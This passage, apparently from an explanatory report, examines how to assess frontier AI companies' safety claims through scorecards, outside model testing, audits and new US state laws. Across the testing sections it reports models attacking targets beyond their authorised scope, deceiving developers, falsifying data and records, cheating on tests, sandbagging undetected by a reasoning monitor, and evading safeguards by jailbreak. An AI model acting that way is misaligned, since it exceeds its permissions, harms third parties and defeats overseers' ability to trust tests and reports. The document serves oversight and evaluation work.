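The results also depend on who does the scoring. Wang and colleagues' two scorers initially agreed on 363 of 480 yes-or-no decisions, or 76%, while two people answering at random would agree about half the time. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's own study. Three of the study's authors had also helped write the paper that supplied its criteria. The study's authors disclosed the work for G42. These ties are a reason to check the reasoning behind G42's scores, though they don't prove bias.

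Both research teams publish a justification for every score, which makes such checks possible. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the seven experts disagreed or how much weight each gave to a particular failure.

Finally, a scorecard can reward a company for obeying the law. The index lists signing the EU's Code under "voluntary commitment", although signing is one way to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute also says that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership. The institute carried over 35 of the 37 indicators from its previous edition so that readers could follow companies over time. But if a law comes into force between two editions, a rising grade may only show that a company started to comply.

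### Scoring only what exceeds the law

To measure how far a company goes beyond the law, a scorer can work out the mark it would get on each criterion for doing only what the law required of it at the time, then subtract that from its actual mark. If legal compliance alone would earn 50% and the company earned 75%, its voluntary score is 25 percentage points.

The table applies this to a large US developer that has signed the Code, as of December 2026.

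| What a scorecard might reward | The legal position | What still earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | SB 53 requires it | Stricter thresholds or safeguards than the law demands |
| Signing the Code | One way to comply with the AI Act | Only measures that go beyond the Code |
| Publishing results of risk assessments | SB 53 requires a summary | Full results and methods |
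| A yearly outside review of whether the company follows its policy | No state law requires one before 2028 | The whole promise |

With the correction, a company that only publishes a framework would lose much of its credit, while one that promises an outside review would keep it. Scorers would also have to state which laws they think apply, so that others could challenge those assumptions. They would still have to judge what mark a company deserves for only complying with the law.

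Scorers should publish a company's voluntary score alongside its total score, and say separately whether the company appears to be meeting its legal duties. Companies face different laws, so one with strict legal duties could get a lower voluntary score than a competitor with few, even if its models were safer. And when Illinois starts to require audits in 2028, a company that already pays for one will lose some of its voluntary score without having changed anything. That is the right result for a measure of voluntary effort, but someone choosing which company to trust with a dangerous model needs to know about all of its safeguards, including those the law requires.

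## Testing the models independently

Someone outside the company has to run a model to find out what it can do, because scorecards and policy comparisons don't measure this. Outside tests can help check claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability or that a safeguard works. Safeguards include the restraint trained into the model itself, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the "primary lever" against misbehaviour.

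Testing a model doesn't show whether the company follows its own procedures. An evaluator could find that an OpenAI model can break into a corporate network without learning whether the company's Safety Advisory Group ever saw the result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that risk also depends on a company's hardware and governance, and that a model can do harm even if it never reaches customers. They therefore propose separate levels of assurance for audits of whole companies.

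### What a result can prove

Breaking into a well-defended test network once shows that a model has the capability, but even a hundred failures don't show that it lacks it, because a better prompt or a longer run might still succeed. OpenAI accepts this in its compliance framework, where it treats a one-time capability test as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling".

Tests of safeguards, like penetration tests, are conclusive only when an attack succeeds, so evaluators measure how much effort a bypass takes, which is more useful than a claim that a model is "robust". By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a trick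 that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of request, had risen from minutes to several hours.

Testers can also underrate a flaw they have already found. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two vulnerabilities and at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to attackers. CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time, and it would have let an attacker control the systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

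Evaluators can estimate how often a model misbehaves, even if it does so rarely, by running it many times. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent runs, its rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Zero failures in 20,000 runs therefore suggest a rate below 0.015%, which could still mean up to about 150 failures in a million tasks. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in the test, and only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

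### Levels of access

What an evaluator can check depends on what the developer provides.

| Access | Claims an evaluator can check | What the evaluator may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | That the safeguards customers meet stop a particular misuse | Capabilities hidden behind refusals |
| Early access | The same, while the company can still fix faults before release | Changes the company makes after the test |
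| Safeguards removed | That the model lacks a capability | How much the safeguards would reduce the danger |
| Reasoning and internal signals | That the model isn't holding back or behaving well only because it has noticed the test | Reasoning the model doesn't write down |
| Training information | That the developer didn't train the model on the test or something close to it | Anything missing from the developer's records |

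Refusals can hide what a model is able to do. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological threats. Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning sign for its High tier. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score rose to 90%. That is deliberately an upper limit, so Astra's real ability could be above or below 80%. An evaluator who saw only the first score might have concluded that Astra lacked the capability.

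"Safeguards removed" can mean several things. A developer may switch off its classifiers but leave the model trained to refuse requests. Testers learn more from a "helpful-only" version, which has minimal guardrails of any kind.

Evaluators' access to a model's reasoning also varies. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. It couldn't do this for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for part of its comparison. AISI found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing when Astra worked on long simulated cyberattacks. An evaluator who relied on those summaries could have missed most of the model's reasoning. OpenAI is studying whether internal signals, the numbers a model computes as it works, could help where written reasoning falls short.

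Outside experts need to know how a model was trained because it can learn to pass a particular test without becoming safer in general. OpenAI writes that it built several of Astra's alignment tests after training ended. That is reassuring if true, but an outsider would need training records to confirm it.

### Does outside testing exceed the law?

The EU's Code of Practice already calls for signatories to have new frontier models tested by outside experts, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies. Companies that have signed the Code are therefore mostly complying with it when they arrange such testing.

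The Code also says evaluators should get adequate access, information, time and resources. Adequate access could, for example, include chains of thought, internal signals and a version with minimal guardrails, and adequate information could include training data and earlier test results. The developer can withhold access that would endanger the model's security. The Code recommends giving evaluators twenty business days, but this is not a fixed minimum.

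OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI therefore deserve little credit just for having outsiders test a new model they sell in the EU. They can still go further than the Code, for instance by letting evaluators publish without the company's approval or by arranging tests of models that only their own staff will use.

American law requires much less. California's SB 53 lets a large developer report that no outsiders took part in testing, unless its own framework promised to involve them. OpenAI's framework states only that the company "may" seek outside input.

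OpenAI describes its agreements with AISI and CAISI as voluntary. But a test under either agreement could also help OpenAI comply with the Code, if the institute meets the Code's conditions for an external evaluator. Before crediting OpenAI with going beyond the law for an AISI test, an expert should ask whether OpenAI also relied on that test in its report to the EU's AI Office.

### AISI's test of whether Astra stays within bounds

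When OpenAI released Astra, it claimed the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". AISI had tested a very similar behavior before the release, with Astra's cyber classifiers switched off.

AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets outside a cybersecurity exercise, particularly through supply chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people use. It simulated difficult exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other AI models generated the responses to Astra's actions, so Astra could not reach any real system.

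Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

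OpenAI's own test gave the opposite ranking. The company hid an off-limits target near the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark, the kind of problem its models were working on when they attacked Hugging Face. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

Both results can be right, because OpenAI designed its test after the Hugging Face hack to look for similar misconduct, while AISI modelled its test on recent attacks against open-source software. Together, the results support the claim that Astra is more restrained than its predecessor in some situations and less restrained in others, which is narrower than OpenAI's claim.

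The wording of the task also made a large difference. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the behaviour appeared in 2 of 500 runs.

The 12% in the system card doesn't match the 29.2% in the later report. The two figures may come from different sets of runs or rely on different definitions of an attack, so nobody should average them or pick the more convenient one.

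OpenAI controlled the first publication, a summary of AISI's findings in the system card of 3 September. AISI published its own post on 28 September. OpenAI's summary gives no rates for earlier models, perhaps because AISI hadn't finished the comparison. Someone who read only that summary would not learn that Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Apollo's three days with Astra

Apollo's test was relevant to OpenAI's broader claim that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, meaning that it more reliably acts as its developer intends. OpenAI gave Apollo three days with a near-final version. On two of those days, Apollo had fast access and could see the model's reasoning.

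In one of six simulated settings, Astra worked on research into the welfare of AI models and had an opportunity to falsify the data. It falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo then ran a control in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs.

Apollo concluded that these low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the testing period was short and Astra's reasoning often showed awareness of a test. It did so in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. OpenAI controlled the system card in which these findings appeared, and to its credit it included Apollo's caveat. A reader who saw only the comparison of 0.17% with 36% would take the results as good evidence of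 Astra's alignment, which Apollo did not.

### The hardened network

In December 2026 AISI published a test of a different kind of claim. OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, meaning it believes the capability is present. Outside testers can confirm a capability by demonstrating it much more firmly than they can confirm its absence by failing to demonstrate it.

AISI's simulated company network, called Zero Energy, had three separate zones, automated protection on its computers and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with network access but no login credentials, and had to obtain an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) from the research zone. AISI disabled the models' safeguards for the test.

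Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost per solution of $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

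These results support OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as highly dangerous in the wrong hands. But AISI listed several reasons not to assume that Astra could break into any well-defended company. Nobody was watching the network and responding to the attack, AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

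AISI published these results and their flaws itself, which makes the account less dependent on OpenAI. An expert should still ask whether OpenAI had a right to review the text.

Irregular, a second evaluator, found a similar jump in Astra's abilities using other tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on hard challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for Astra. Neither model solved any challenge that Irregular rates as elite. Because the two evaluators used different tasks, their results together are stronger evidence than either alone, at least that Astra's abilities increased.

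### Why a capability can look absent

Evaluators call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and a time limit alone can do this. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, at least six of the model's eleven successes would have counted as failures. The zero for GPT-5.6 Sol likewise means it never succeeded within the time and budget AISI gave it.

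Computing budgets have the same effect. In an earlier simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, AISI found that models kept making progress as it raised their budgets, up to 100 million tokens per run. Evaluators can plot results against budget. If results are still improving at the largest budget tested, they haven't found the model's limit. They can also try several sets of tools and prompts, and repeat each test enough times to notice an occasional success.

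Cheating causes the opposite error, because a model that finds the answer by a forbidden shortcut looks more capable than it is. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. An evaluator therefore has to read many of the transcripts, or search them with software, as well as count the successes.

Short access makes independent testing harder. AISI said limited time had made its study of how easily humans can monitor Astra less thorough. It could not complete its tests of Astra acting as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra evades monitoring in practice.

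The tested version may also differ from the one customers use. Apollo tested a near-final model, and AISI often tests configurations that no customer can buy. Developers also keep changing models, their tools and their safeguards after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want evaluators to state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change.

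Realistic tests can be dangerous. On 28 July AISI gave agents live internet access during a cybersecurity exercise. It later found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, the agents targeted real people and organisations. OpenAI says AISI's instructions hadn't made clear how the agents could use the internet. Incidents like this push evaluators towards simulations, which models recognise more easily.

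### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse because it believes its actions will have no consequences. AISI considers this the main limitation of its September result. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly judges them to be fake, the 29.2% is much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet.

But a model can be wrong about whether its surroundings are simulated. AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so an evaluator can't dismiss an attack just because the model called its surroundings simulated.

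A model that recognizes a test could fail it on purpose, which is most troublesome when a developer claims that the model lacks a capability. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. The experiment weakens any claim about Astra that depends on a low score, although it doesn't show that Astra would underperform without being told to.

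One way evaluators can reduce the problem is to make tests more realistic and measure how well they succeeded. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff with simulated tools, then asked another model to pick the real record from each pair of real and simulated runs. It wrongly picked Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even so, Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% of the original records.

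Another method is to exclude the runs in which a model mentions a test and see whether the result changes. When OpenAI did this, Astra had about 57% fewer cases of serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all runs. This is mildly reassuring, but the method can't exclude runs in which the model noticed the test and didn't write that down. AISI found that Astra can solve much harder maths problems than its predecessor without writing any reasoning, so silent recognition is a realistic worry.

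Evaluators can also change one feature of a test at a time, as AISI did with its instructions and Apollo with its explanation of the harm. They can keep their tests secret from developers and remove clues about who is running them. Removing those clues takes some care. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it. Evaluators can also practise on models instructed to underperform, to learn which detection methods work. AISI tried ten such methods in an exercise it published in December 2025. None of these measures lets an evaluator be certain that a model behaved naturally.

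### How to read "tested by independent experts"

When developers give outsiders non-public access, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such tests. A system card that mentions independent experts should therefore prompt these questions:

- Who were the evaluators, who paid them, and who chose the tests?
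- Which of the company's claims does each test bear on, and is the claim broader than the test?
- Which version did they test, and what did the company change before release?
- How many working days did they have, compared with the twenty that the Code recommends?
- Which safeguards did the company switch off, and did the model still refuse requests?
- Could the evaluators read the model's full reasoning, or only summaries?
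- How much time and computing power did each run get, and was performance still improving at the limit?
- How often did the model show that it recognised a test, and how might that have affected the result?
- Who wrote the summary in the system card, and does it include the evaluators' own caveats?
- Could the evaluators publish a separate account without the company's approval, a right that matters just as much for those who work inside the company?

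## Auditing the company

Outside tests show what a model can do, but checking whether a company follows its own procedures requires an audit. The auditor compares the company's claims or conduct with stated criteria, using non-public evidence such as minutes, logs and interviews, and then issues a written conclusion.

In Brundage and colleagues' account, the auditor of a frontier developer both verifies the company's claims about its safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. A company could do well on one task and badly on the other, for example by accurately describing a weak safeguard or by misreporting how often a strong one works.

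They also want audits to cover the whole company. For example, a classifier that blocks dangerous requests may pass every test while the company leaves it switched off for the models its own staff use.

### From a promise to an opinion

Suppose a developer's framework contains this rule: "Our safety committee reviews the test results for every new frontier model and approves the model before release." An auditor checking whether the company kept the rule in 2026 has to settle what the rule means before opening any records. Does a retrained version of an old model count as new? Can the committee approve a model on preliminary results? If the auditor and the company agree on the answers in writing, neither can adjust them after seeing the records.

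The auditor also specifies which period, models and parts of the company the audit covers. An audit of only public releases leaves out any model that the company keeps for its own use. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face hack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so an audit of OpenAI's releases could have found every approval in place and missed that model.

The auditor next examines the design of the control, asking whether the rule would work if everyone followed it. Auditors often do this by tracing one release from the first test to the launch. If an engineer can launch a model without the system checking for an approval, the control depends on the engineer remembering to get one. A committee that reports to the executive in charge of the launch date has a different weakness, because that executive may press it to approve the release.

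A well-designed control may still fail in practice, so the auditor then checks whether it operated throughout the year. For each release examined, the auditor collects the test results, the committee's minutes, the approval and the time the model went live. The order of events matters because a model can change after it is approved. If the committee approved a model on 4 March, engineers retrained it that night and customers got it on 5 March, the committee had not approved the version that customers received.

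Interviews fill in what the records leave out. Minutes might show that the committee met and approved a model, while its members recall that they had twenty minutes to read 200 pages. The auditor should choose whom to interview, speak to each person separately, and look for records that support or contradict what they say.

The auditor then reports each deviation, with its cause and seriousness. Skipping the committee before a release breaks the rule whether the cause was a software fault or a desire to beat a competitor, but the second cause reveals much more about the company. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors at this stage, but not influence the conclusions.

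Financial auditors have four standard opinions, which would also suit an AI audit. In an unmodified opinion, the auditor finds that the company met the criteria in all important respects. A qualified opinion makes an exception for a stated problem, and an adverse opinion means that the problems are too widespread for an exception. An auditor who can't get enough evidence to judge should issue a disclaimer of opinion. A company can cause a disclaimer by withholding records, so readers should not treat it as a mild pass.

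Auditors also distinguish between reasonable and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, they do enough work to state that the company complied. For limited assurance, they do less work and state only that they found nothing to suggest that it didn't.

### How many records to check

An auditor rarely has time to read every record, so the strength of the conclusion depends on how many they read and how they choose them. Suppose a share *p* of the records breaks the rule, and the auditor picks *n* of them at random from a large set. The chance that every record picked looks fine is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one failure is:

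1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5% of releases skipped a required step, an auditor who checks 59 records has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. The number of records needed rises quickly as failures become rarer.

| Share of records that break the rule | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

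An auditor who checks 59 records and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 5%. A set of 10,000 decisions could still contain nearly 500 failures. If a report mentions "a sample" without giving its size, readers can't work out how many failures the auditor might have missed.

If 2 of the 59 records break the rule, the best estimate of the failure rate is about 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 12%. A bigger sample would narrow that range, but the auditor should first find out what went wrong in the two cases.

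The calculation holds only if the auditor picks files at random from a complete list. If the company picks the 59 files, it can pick only good ones. An auditor who starts from the committee's approvals and looks for the matching releases will never find a release that skipped the committee, because it won't appear in the committee's records. The auditor would find that release by starting from the releases recorded by the servers that run the models and checking each for a matching approval.

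### Few releases, many decisions

The formula doesn't help much with model releases because a company makes so few of them. Suppose it released 20 models in a year and one skipped the committee, a failure rate of 5%. A random sample of ten has only a 50% chance of including that release, and the auditor would have to check 19 to have a 95% chance. It makes more sense to check all 20.

Releases also vary too much for a sample to represent the rest. The committee may review 19 minor updates carefully but yield to competitive pressure on the one flagship model that a competitor is about to overtake. An auditor with limited time should study the most dangerous models in depth, reading drafts of the risk assessment and examining any disagreements among staff, and check minor updates more briefly.

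Companies make other decisions thousands of times a year, such as approving access to model weights or dismissing a security alert. Checking a random sample of these decisions works well for learning whether staff generally follow a procedure, but it can easily miss rare violations that matter a great deal. If 10 of 100,000 requests to copy weights bypassed approval, a random sample of 299 would have only about a 3% chance of including any of them, and a single copy in the wrong hands could do serious harm. For this kind of rule, the auditor can use software to check every recorded copy for a matching approval, then investigate each copy that lacks one.

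Some decisions need to be checked by both software and a human auditor. Since the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Software could measure the response time for every alert. Only a person who reads the underlying records can judge whether staff were right to call an alert false, so the auditor would read a sample of those records, weighted towards the alerts that looked most serious.

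### The AI Assurance Levels

Two audits of the same company can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on what the auditors saw and how much they relied on the company's own claims. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe these differences.

| Level | Access and evidence | Confidence it supports | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
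| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | Matches the best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Conclusions about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Direct checks on more of the facts, across all relevant systems, processes and risks | At AAL-4, that the company has not deceived the auditors about anything important | Not yet feasible |

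A level describes the audit rather than the company. A developer could fail an AAL-2 audit, and one that passes an AAL-1 audit may be less safe than an unaudited competitor. Higher levels cost more, so Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art.

They want auditors to have access, in proportion to the level, to information that includes model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. METR and Redwood had some of this access when they investigated the Hugging Face hack, but they agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, so their work falls short of the company-wide assessment that AAL-2 calls for.

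A yearly audit suits the parts of a company that change slowly, such as its governance. For the rest, Brundage and colleagues would add reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of things that change daily, such as a deployed system's configuration.

### If the company lies

At AAL-1 and AAL-2, a determined company could probably fool its auditors. It might hide a training run, give the auditors a safer model than the one its customers use, coach its staff, or write the minutes of a meeting months later. To rule this out, an audit must rest on evidence that the company couldn't easily have faked.

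Tamper-evident records are one source of such evidence. A computer can reduce any file to a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters the file. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and the company regularly gives the latest hash to an outsider. If someone rewrites a March entry in June, the later hashes will no longer match the ones the outsider holds.

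A tamper-evident log would also help guard against tampering by the models, since some agents in the Hugging Face hack falsified their own records. But it can't show that its entries were true when written, or that they cover every event.

Hashes can also show whether the company has switched models. The auditor takes a hash of the weights during testing and compares it with a hash of the weights used to serve customers. If the company controls the computer that calculates the second hash, the auditor is still trusting the company, so the check needs hardware or software that both sides can trust.

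Hidden training runs are easier to spot from the computing power they use. Suppose a company's chips spend 60% of their working time on declared training runs and 25% on serving customers. The auditor can ask what the chips were doing for the other 15%. The answer is more reliable if the auditor measured the chips' use independently, for instance from a data centre's electricity consumption.

These techniques exist in other settings, but using them together in a company that trains frontier models would be new. Brundage and colleagues call for research on them and for early trials at the leading developers. Until those trials succeed, even a good audit depends partly on the company's honesty and on the penalties for lying to an auditor.

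### What Illinois will require

Illinois will be the first state to require an audit, starting on 1 January 2028, but lawyers and journalists have described the audit in incompatible ways. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to safety audits of frontier AI models. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an annual audit of a developer's compliance, and Latham & Watkins calls it a "third-party audit requirement". An Axios report, reposted by Ya Libnan as *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), says the audit covers only whether developers implement their own frameworks.

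According to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10 of the act. The audit therefore covers more than the framework, but not the whole act.

| Duty under the Illinois act | Part of the audit? |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework, follow it and review it every year | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Yes |
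| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes |
| Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| File a yearly disclosure statement | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | No |

An auditor can check whether staff responded to a critical safety incident as the company's framework requires, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to such incidents, and the company must follow it. The 72-hour deadline itself is outside the audit.

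Section 10 does not require the auditor to decide whether a model is safe. If a framework sets a dangerously high threshold and the company applies it faithfully, the auditor should find that the company complied. The auditor comes closest to judging safety when checking compliance with the ban on misleading statements, which might require asking whether the company had reasonable grounds for claiming that a model posed little risk.

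The act requires the company to give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the act. The company may forbid copying and require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises. The auditor must have relevant technical experience and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

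The auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority, so a critical auditor can say more than pass or fail. Finally, the auditor must describe the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed, so readers can check whether the report gives a sample size.

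The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. If either asks to see the report, the company may still withhold the redacted parts. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first report may not appear until well after January 2028.

A company that fails to get an audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. It cannot be fined just for receiving a critical report, but it can be fined for departing from its framework, and the Attorney General could use the report to decide where to look.

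If Illinois accepts a federal law in place of its own act, that law's audits must cover incident reporting and the company's assessments of catastrophic risk. The state's own audit does not cover incident reports.

### California regulates the auditors

California has so far addressed who may audit AI systems but hasn't required anyone to have an audit. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

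A developer can ignore every organisation on both lists without breaking either law. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the two bills, and they deserve some credit for supporting better auditing. But their endorsements are not audits and don't commit either company to hire an auditor.

SB 813 gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to set up its system. Newsom brought the work forward on 18 September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish its criteria and application procedures for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline. Work on the register is due by 1 December 2027, which Newsom described as "a full year" earlier, according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*. The order places no new duty on developers.

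The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described two sets of standards in an earlier draft of SB 813, one for whether a system meets California's legal requirements and another for whether it "substantially exceeds" them. Neither set appears in the official summary of the final law. Without such standards, each auditor will have to work out where the legal minimum ends.

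The register could turn out to be narrow. A 2025 draft of AB 1405 defined a "covered audit" as one that another state law required, according to the same committee's analysis. If the final law keeps that definition, a developer's voluntary audit may fall outside its rules.

The executive order also asked for advice on making audits compulsory, including by stationing auditors inside the companies. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the resulting report recommends that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Verification organisations would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites Anadolu Agency. California's officials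 would therefore see more than Illinois's will. The recommendations would become binding only if legislators passed them, and legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December.

A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. In September, Anthropic backed it and OpenAI backed a narrower version. If it passed, developers would face tests of their models in Massachusetts and audits of their procedures in Illinois, and could pass either check while failing the other.

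### Anthropic's voluntary review

Anthropic promises a yearly outside review in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is the closest voluntary counterpart to the Illinois audit. As in Illinois, a good result would show that the company did what it said it would, but not that its safeguards were strong enough.

The review could still reveal more than the compulsory audit, because Anthropic's voluntary policy contains more specific promises than its compliance framework. Outsiders can't check from public documents whether at least 200 employees received each unredacted risk report, or whether Anthropic's leaders had good reasons for deciding that a report didn't need full external review, but a reviewer could check both.

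Illinois has stronger rules about the audit itself. Its act gives the auditor a right to the necessary material, whereas a voluntary reviewer has only the access that Anthropic grants. The act also bans financial ties and requires publication.

A promise to commission an outside review doesn't prove that anyone has completed one. Anthropic's October 2024 account of its first year under the policy was a self-assessment. Before crediting the company with an outside review, an expert needs to know who did it, which months and procedures it covered, what the reviewer could see and what they concluded. If Anthropic can't supply at least the reviewer's name and a date, the expert should credit it only with promising a review.

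### Can a company's own rules serve as criteria?

The most basic objection to these audits is that the company writes the rules it is audited against, which is also the objection behind Gallagher's criticism of Anthropic's compliance framework. Companies might weaken their frameworks before 2028 to make a clean report more likely, since Illinois law lets them change a framework if they publish the change and a justification.

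Financial auditing avoids this problem because companies don't write their own accounting rules, and auditors compare the accounts with standards that apply to everyone. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards of this kind. They would have auditors judge a company against regulations and industry best practices as well as its own policies, and choose their own measures instead of approving the company's. California's panel would have the state set the baseline.

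Until such standards exist, an audit against a company's own rules can still catch a company that writes demanding rules and breaks them, which outsiders can't do by reading documents. If an auditor confirms that a company followed its framework and its models still cause harm, the company can't blame a failure to follow the framework, and the fault must lie largely in the framework itself.

### Too few auditors, paid by their clients

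The six companies that signed the White House accord are supposed to have hired external auditors by 31 December 2026, four months before California has to publish its criteria for verification organisations. Illinois requires its auditors to have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Most of these people work for the developers or recently did, and the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues want between industry and audit jobs would leave even fewer available.

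The work is also expensive. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood roughly $400,000 in free credits for an investigation that covered little more than one week of activity.

For the first few years, the shortage is less serious than it sounds, because only a handful of developers need auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that accounting firms, which know how to test controls, could work with specialist organisations that know how to test models. Software can also do some of the checking. But if the market grows too quickly, it could fill up with firms that can do little more than complete a checklist, and a developer that wants an easy pass would have reason to choose one of them.

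The company chooses and pays its auditor, so even an honest auditor who wants next year's contract may be tempted to give the company the benefit of the doubt. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies.

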